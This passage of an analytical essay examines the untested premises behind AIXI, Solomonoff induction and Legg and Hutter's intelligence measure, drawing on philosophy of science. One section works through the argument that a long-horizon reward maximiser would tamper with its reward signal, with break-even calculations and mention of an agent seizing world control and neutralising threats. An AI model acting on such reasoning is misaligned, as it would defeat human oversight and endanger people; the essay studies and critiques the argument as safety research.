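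Reasoning before answering seems to make models' choices more consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found that models that reason first violated them less often. One such model, Qwen3, chose between a certain sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value. When told to act as if afraid, it refused every gamble. Wasson and colleagues ran all their models without reasoning, so their results may overstate the inconsistency of models that reason.

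An answer to a hypothetical choice may not reveal a preference either. Tak and colleagues print a trace in which a model, offered a choice of $20 or $30, reasons that it cannot receive money and should answer "indifferent", but then picks the $30. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

These experiments test whether the reward premise describes particular systems. So far it fits choices about money fairly well and moral choices poorly. As with people, inconsistent choices do not refute the norm. Consistent choices would not support it either, because a model may have learned to calculate expected values from textbooks that recommend doing so. Andrews also stresses that a perfectly consistent model can still have terrible goals.

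### What separation can cost

A computer that runs an agent takes up space, uses electricity and can break. AIXI's equations leave all this out, but many models omit physical details without much harm. For example, a chess program does not need to model the heat of its processor, because the heat does not affect the game.

A trading game shows how the omission can matter. A robot runs a computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. In each round, the robot and a trader can cooperate and earn 2 each. The robot can instead cheat a cooperating trader, earning 3 and leaving the trader with nothing, but working out how to cheat takes a lot of computing. If the trader refuses to deal, each earns 1.

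The trader measures the robot's temperature and refuses to deal whenever it is hot. The robot is always hot because it tests a huge number of programs before every action, even cooperating. It earns 1 point in each of 1,000 rounds, while a ten-line program that always cooperates stays cool and earns 2,000 points in total.

More experience does not help the robot. It may correctly predict that the trader will refuse whatever the robot does, and even learn that heat is the reason. But its equations let it choose only among its listed actions, which do not include thinking less. The regret bounds for prediction do not help either, because they limit only prediction errors, and the robot's predictions are right.

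Defenders of AIXI can reply that a designer could add a switch that turns the processor off for a round and makes the agent cooperate by default. Pressing the switch would be an action with ordinary consequences, and AIXI could learn to use it. Defenders can treat damage to the agent in the same way. An environment in which a certain action leads to blank observations and zero reward forever is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight and can learn from warnings that the action is dangerous.

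This reply holds for many of the failures critics describe, but it depends on the designer knowing in advance which side effects will matter. The error is therefore small when the agent's inner workings have little effect on its rewards, but it can be large when other agents inspect its program or when the agent must change its own program.

### Agents inside the history they predict

A more general repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts, whereas joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same programs must predict both.

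The change can stop AIXI from learning even a trivial environment. Suppose every percept copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI has the copying rule among its hypotheses, so its total loss in predicting the percepts is at most a fixed number of bits. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's loss on the percepts grows without limit for some sequences of actions.

The mistake arises because the universal prior gives some probability to the sequence stopping. If we rescale the probabilities of the next symbol to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. So in the copying example, the original version keeps giving too much probability to there being no percept, rather than to the wrong percept. Whether the rescaled version can also learn environments that involve chance is an open problem.

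The failure also requires a specially chosen, uncomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume worst-case actions because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it cannot be expected to learn its own behaviour. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

They think more highly of a version that uses a "reflective oracle", a device that answers certain questions about programs that can also consult it. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include agents like itself. This solves the problem of self-reference, but the agent still has unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's model is at the other extreme, treating the agent as only a set of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to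 capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that one with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Agents smaller than their world

Real agents also have far less memory than the world around them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* builds this limit into its model. The environment is an unlimited grid of cells that, like Conway's Game of Life, can carry out any computation. The agent is a pattern in a finite region of the grid. Some cells at its edge supply its inputs, others carry its outputs, and the cells inside store what it has learned.

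We can accurately describe an agent that is physically part of its world in the usual way, as exchanging observations and actions with a separate environment, as long as everything that affects the region from outside arrives through the input cells. The trader's thermometer would make this description inaccurate unless we counted the robot's heat as one of its outputs.

The region's size limits what the agent can do. With ten bits of memory, for example, it has at most 1,024 internal states. If its inputs stay constant and it follows fixed rules, its outputs must start repeating within 1,024 steps. Unlike AIXI, even a larger agent has such a limit, because the grid always contains more than the agent does.

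The researchers conclude that an agent in this position should keep learning instead of settling on a fixed policy. They prove this for agents that maximise "interactivity", which is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent's interactivity is high when its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. In practice, interactivity is measured as the difference between the prediction errors of a learner that keeps updating and those of a copy that has stopped. In the experiment, an agent that observed only its own actions had to keep this difference high. Networks made only of linear layers succeeded, and larger ones did better, while standard nonlinear networks failed.

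The proof depends heavily on the choice of goal. If a learner stops updating, it is identical to the copy, so its measured interactivity is zero by definition. An agent that maximises reward instead may have no reason to keep learning if a simple fixed policy already earns the maximum. Researchers could measure how much reward an agent loses under the separation premise by giving the same learner pairs of tasks that are identical except that, in one, its computing, memory or hardware affects the outcome.

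## How far untested premises limit confidence in the theories

Paired tasks of this kind would measure the loss caused by assuming one premise. Nobody has comparable measurements for the other premises, and no stream of data could settle whether nature is computable. Philosophers of science have long asked how much to trust a theory when we cannot check its premises one at a time.

### Premises tested in groups

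In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis. To derive a prediction from a law, a physicist must also make assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, and a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is false. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the large planets, and calculated where another one must be. Observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet near the Sun, but no such planet exists. Newton's theory was at fault, and Albert Einstein's theory of gravity explained the discrepancy in 1915. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's argument in 1951, claiming that we can keep any statement,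 whatever we observe, if we change enough of our other beliefs.

Tests of AIXI always involve an extra assumption, because nobody can run AIXI itself. When MC-AIXI failed to learn to chase ghosts in Pac-Man, the most obvious explanation was its restriction to a limited number of recent bits, not the universal prior. Probability theory supports this reasoning, because the failure of a rough approximation is weak evidence against the theory behind it. Suppose we are 95% confident in a core theory and, independently, 60% confident that an approximation is good enough. Suppose also that a prediction is certain to succeed if both are right and has an even chance otherwise. If it fails, our confidence in the approximation should drop from 60% to 7%, but our confidence in the core theory should drop only from 95% to 88%.

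The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists may deliberately protect a core theory in this way, provided that their adjustments to other assumptions predict new facts and some of these predictions turn out to be true, as happened with Neptune. In his terms, a research programme has a "hard core" that its members agree not to give up and a surrounding belt of assumptions that they adjust. He called a programme degenerating if its adjustments only explain away failures.

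By this standard, work on AIXI has a mixed record, because it has been productive as mathematics but has made few risky predictions. Researchers have added reflective oracles, more general utility functions and usable approximations. They have also proved many new theorems, including unwelcome ones such as Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring, which is a sign of a healthy field. But Lakatos asked for new facts about the world, and theorems about AIXI would be true in any world. The transfer from random programs to other data is perhaps the best candidate for such a fact, though it does not depend on the exact universal prior.

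### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. In one of his examples, the leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves don't calculate anything, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will be denser on the sunny side. Similarly, a defender of AIXI could concede that no real system has unlimited computing power but argue that capable systems may behave as if they maximised expected reward.

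The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that accepting Friedman's argument is like buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. The buyer cares only about how the car will run, but the state of the engine is evidence about how it will run on roads the buyer has not tried. This reply applies strongly to AIXI, because researchers have tested its approximations on small games, while people use the theory to draw conclusions about machines far more capable than any in those tests. The assumption of stable preferences also fits language models' choices about money much better than their moral choices, which is another reason for caution. Friedman's argument justifies relying on unrealistic premises where someone has checked the predictions, but it gives little reason to rely on those premises elsewhere.

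### Carr's defence of ideals

If a theory is a norm, nobody needs to check its predictions. Philosophers who study ideal reasoners, such as people who know every logical consequence of their beliefs, often face the objection that no human could meet the standards they describe. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Jennifer Carr (2022) replies by comparing these standards to library rules, which require borrowers to return books on time, to pay a fine if they are late, and to answer the collections agency if they have not paid. Someone with an overdue book can no longer follow the first rule, but the rules still apply to them. Likewise, we ought never to lose evidence, but if we have forgotten some, our beliefs ought to fit what we remember. In Carr's view, both requirements belong to the same scale and differ only in which limitations we take as given.

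Carr's main argument is that only the top of this scale is free of convention. She imagines a "Fictional Lagrange" who infers in a single step from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but most people would call the belief a lucky guess. Her explanation is that people with limited minds need to agree on a manageable set of rules, although other sets would have worked equally well. We also tend to excuse limited memory but not wishful thinking, and she finds no sharp line between the limitations we excuse and those we criticise. An unlimited reasoner could follow every valid rule, so these choices would be unnecessary.

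If Carr is right, AIXI's unlimited computing power is no objection to it as a norm. But the universal prior depends on a reference machine, and nobody has found a privileged one, so the theory contains the kind of arbitrary choice that Carr wants ideals to avoid. She remarks that objective forms of Bayesianism might belong partly to the study of non-ideal reasoning if a convention determines which standards are correct, and the same would then be true of Solomonoff's theory.

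The claim that an ideal is useful because we can approximate it is also doubtful. Carr points out that the second-best state need not be the one closest to the best. In *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, Marc-Kevin Daoust adds that measuring how far we are from an ideal requires imagining an ideal reasoner with the same information as us, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a robot may know that it has only one gigabyte of memory, but an agent with unlimited memory could not know this about itself.

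### Ngo's comparison with momentum and fitness

People similarly disagree about whether intelligence has a simple theory at all. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, an online reference page, the AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one short equation. Biologists need the concept of fitness but have no simple equation for it, because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and surroundings.

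Ngo was sceptical of this realism and did not think AIXI was the simple, powerful theory that realists hope for. He compared it to using physics to describe biology, since physics covers every organism in principle but is not a useful theory of any of them. On this view, all the theorems about AIXI could be true and still explain little about real intelligence. Ngo later accepted something close to the realism he had criticised. The participants do not agree on what the dispute is about, and some defenders of theoretical work deny that its value depends on realism.

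Part of the dispute could be testable. Momentum is a useful concept because we can measure it before a collision and use it to predict what happens afterwards. A comparable theory of intelligence would define a quantity that we could measure on some tasks and use to predict performance on very different ones. Researchers in the area may not want such tests. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the study of idealised agents as neither quite mathematics, whose axioms need not correspond to anything real, nor quite science, whose theories must match observations. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant. This may describe early theoretical work fairly, but it does not explain what would show that a framework is wrong.

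### Robustness analysis

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, recommends checking that the central results about ideal reasoners also hold in other contexts. Scientists who work with simplified models do something similar, called robustness analysis. They derive a conclusion, then change the assumptions they doubt and see whether the conclusion still follows.

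Aki Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, illustrates this with a standard model of predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, their rates of change are

dx/dt = αx − βxy and dy/dt = −γy + δxy

The average numbers over a full cycle are x = γ/δ for prey and y = α/β for predators. With α = 1, β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, there are 50 prey and 10 predators on average. If fishing removes both species at a rate of 0.2, α falls to 0.8 and γ rises to 0.7, so the averages become 70 prey and 8 predators. Removing both species at the same rate therefore increases the average number of prey. Vito Volterra used this result to explain why predators became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing.

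The model assumes, unrealistically, that prey cannot hide. Later researchers derived the same result for prey that can. Lehtinen concludes that they should stop regarding the assumption about hiding as necessary and become more confident that the result depends on the model's core, in which predators gain from prey and prey lose to predators.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that deriving a result again is not the same as collecting new data. Lehtinen accepts that robustness alone is not empirical evidence, but argues that it still informs people who do not know all the logical consequences of their assumptions. In *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness*, Lehtinen adds that observations supporting a model's other results can indirectly support the robust result.

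The method also depends on varying the right assumptions. Margherita Harris explains in *Robustness Reexamined* (2025) that Bayesian accounts have typically relied on probabilistic independence to describe what makes sources of evidence diverse. Models that share a premise are not independent in the relevant way. If ten versions of AIXI all assume a computable environment, their agreement gives no reason to think the conclusion would hold without that assumption.

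### Are prediction errors bounded in total?

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from a computable measure μ, then the expected total of the squared differences between his predictor's forecasts and the true probabilities satisfies

Σ E[(M(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 347. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the predictor makes at most about 34,700 such forecasts on average, however long the sequence is.

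The theorem uses the computability premise and a version of the simplicity premise. As with the regret bound, any other positive weights give a finite limit, with −log₂ of the weight on μ replacing K(μ). The preference for simplicity therefore affects only the size of the limit.

If μ is not computable, the conclusion holds only in a weaker form, the regret bound. By Putnam's argument, it does not hold at all if the predictor must be one that a computer can run.

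The proof does not use the reward premise. Separation is more complicated, because forecasts can influence what happens. If a respected forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The regret bound still holds for the events that occurred, and a rival that gave the bank a low chance of failing scores badly. But the bank might have survived if people had listened to the rival, so the bound no longer shows which forecaster they should have followed.

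### Does Legg and Hutter's measure rank agents by intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over the computable environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. All four premises go into this formula. The sum covers only computable environments, the weights favour simple ones, V adds up rewards, and the agent's computing has no effect on the environment except through its actions.

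The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking. In an invented example with only two environments, their complexities are 3 and 5 bits on one machine, and 5 and 3 bits on another.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.109 |

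A robust ranking must hold for all positive weights, so the higher-ranked agent must do at least as well as the other in every environment. No two agents that follow fixed rules and behave differently can meet this condition. If some reward is still available when they first respond differently to the same history, then one computable environment produces that history and rewards only the first agent's action, while another produces it and rewards only the second agent's, so each agent does better in one of the two. Robustness analysis therefore removes the ranking unless we restrict the environments or the machines.

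Relaxing the other premises also changes the ranking. An agent that thinks for a long time may score well in the formula but do badly in a world where computing has drawbacks, as with the robot that is always hot. A highly capable agent that pursues something other than the given reward gets a low score, because the formula counts its lack of interest in that reward as a lack of ability.

Even a stable ranking might not measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter report that human intelligence tests give stable scores that predict academic performance. They find it less clear what would validate a test for animals, and remark that if the standard were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent form of life. Their own measure has the same problem. They derived it from an ordering of agents in which AIXI comes first, so AIXI's high score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.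 The measure would have better support if, with the machine fixed in advance, its scores predicted how well agents do on tasks not used to calculate them.

### Would a reward maximiser seize control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would probably interfere with the process that gives it rewards. Suppose people send a high reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that its goal is to satisfy them, or that it is to receive the reward signal. As long as nobody interferes with the signal, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. The agent can tell the hypotheses apart only by interfering.

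A simplified example shows when this would be worth trying. The agent earns 0.6 per step through honest work and has T steps left. It gives a probability p to the hypothesis that only the signal matters. If that hypothesis is true, interfering earns 1 at every step. If it is false, interfering earns 0 for one step, after which the agent returns to honest work. The expected gain from interfering is

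0.4pT − 0.6(1 − p)

With p = 1%, the agent loses by interfering if it has 10 steps left, but gains about 39 points if it has 10,000. It breaks even at about 149 steps.

The conclusion depends heavily on the reward premise, especially on a long time horizon. Cohen and colleagues discuss alternative agents that look only a short way ahead, imitate people, avoid risk or infer people's goals from their behaviour, and raise concerns about each. The simplicity premise affects the conclusion through the value of p. If the prior makes the signal hypothesis a million times less likely than the intended one, the agent needs about 1.5 million steps to break even. The universal prior determines p only once someone specifies a machine.

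The argument hardly depends on whether the whole environment is computable, because it requires only that the agent considers these two hypotheses. It also does not require a strict separation between agent and environment. Even AIXI can represent a plan to tamper with the equipment that delivers its reward, because that equipment is part of the environment. An embedded agent might have further options, such as changing the reward records in its own memory.

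Other necessary premises do not appear in AIXI's equations. The example assumes that interfering is possible and that a failed attempt sets the agent back only one step. If people would permanently shut off all rewards after a failed attempt, the agent should interfere only if p is above 60%. An agent that wants to keep its reward long term must also deal with people who would stop it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which an agent takes over the world, neutralises all threats to its control and then gives itself the maximum reward. Predicting this outcome requires assumptions about the agent's power as well as its goals.

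### How doubt about a premise affects a conclusion

The law of total probability shows how doubt about premises affects a conclusion. If A is the statement that all the premises of an argument are true and C is its conclusion, then

P(C) = P(C | A) · P(A) + P(C | not A) · P(not A)

If a proof from premises A to conclusion C is valid, P(C | A) is 1, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises taken together. The difference between the two probabilities depends on P(C | not A), the chance that the conclusion is true even though some premise is false, and the proof provides no information about that chance.

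As an illustration, suppose that three premises together imply that a future system would seize control of its reward. The probabilities are invented:

- The system maximises its long-run expected reward: 50%.
- If so, it takes seriously the hypothesis that the signal is the goal: 80%.
- If both are true, it can test this cheaply and people cannot stop it: 60%.

The probability that all three premises are true is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24%. If the system has a 10% chance of seizing control when at least one premise is false, the overall probability that it seizes control is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.1, or about 32%. If that chance is 60%, the overall probability is about 70%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of every premise and still disagree strongly about how likely the system is to seize control.

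Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* applies this kind of reasoning to a stronger conclusion. It assigns probabilities to six assumptions and to different possible futures, and argues that such systems have a more than 35% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Stating the numbers lets critics identify where they disagree, but small disagreements about each assumption compound. If the six assumptions are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 53% when each has a probability of 90%, and 26% when each has a probability of 80%.

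The illustration also shows what robustness analysis achieves. If someone proves the same conclusion without the third premise, the minimum probability rises from 24% to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, although nobody has made a new observation and the two remaining premises are no more probable than before. Orzack and Sober are right that the evidence has not changed, and Lehtinen is right that a person who did not know about the second proof has learned something.

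A proof does not by itself support its premises. If someone gives the premises a probability of 30% and the conclusion 5%, a valid proof shows that these numbers are inconsistent. The person may raise the probability of the conclusion, but may just as reasonably lower that of the premises. Observing that the conclusion is true does support the premises. Their probability then becomes P(A)/P(C), where A stands for the premises and C for the conclusion. For example, if premises with a probability of 10% imply a result with a probability of 20%, observing that result raises the probability of the premises to 50%. If the result already had a probability of 95%, observing it raises the probability of the premises only to 10.5%. Einstein's calculation for Mercury supported his theory because astronomers had already measured an effect that Newton's theory could not explain. The success of a flexible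 predictor on text and images is only weak evidence for Solomonoff's premises, because many rival theories would also lead us to expect it.

### Whether untestability does harm

Those who think an untested premise is harmless can argue that if it affects what we will observe, observations can count for or against it, at least to some degree, and if it doesn't, we lose nothing by getting it wrong. The coin with an uncomputable chance of heads fits this argument well, since Laplace's rule predicts its flips almost as well as the true probabilities do. Science also contains many harmless assumptions of this kind. For example, engineers describe positions with infinitely many decimal places, and their bridges are no less safe because no measurement could confirm that space is so finely divided.

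The dilemma is convincing for a forecaster who sees every outcome and can recover from mistakes. It is much less convincing for an agent, because a premise may make no observable difference until the agent does something irreversible. The agent with a dogmatic prior never learns that its fears are unfounded, and the Bayesian agent in the risky worlds discovers the trap only by falling into it. Designers have a similar problem with the reward signal. Until a system has an opportunity to interfere with the signal, its good behaviour may fit both the goal they intended and the goal of receiving the signal.

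A theorem in learning theory also limits what we can expect from very permissive premises. David Balduzzi's *Falsifiable ⟹ Learnable* treats a theory as a set of possible rules for labelling data as 0 or 1. Its falsifiability F is twice the error rate of the best-fitting rule for each labelling, averaged over all possible labellings. A theory that can fit every labelling has F = 0, while a theory with only one rule has F = 1. Balduzzi proves that the best way of using a theory has an expected error rate on new data at most 1 − F above that of the theory's best rule. For a theory that can fit every labelling, this bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing, however well the theory has explained past data. A theory with one rule has no excess error, although the rule may be bad.

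The claim that a data stream is computable does not, by itself, exclude any finite data. Solomonoff's predictor still has a useful guarantee, but only relative to rivals with large enough weights. Balduzzi gives a separate bound for universal induction that depends on how many hypotheses the predictor eliminates as it learns. In both cases, success within a reasonable time depends on narrower assumptions, which can be wrong in ways that matter.

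Doubting the premises is also no reason to believe the conclusion is false. In the illustration, someone who gives the three premises a joint probability of only 24% can be at most 76% confident that the system will leave its reward signal alone. Higher confidence requires separate evidence that such systems are safe, because a weak argument that they are dangerous does not provide it.
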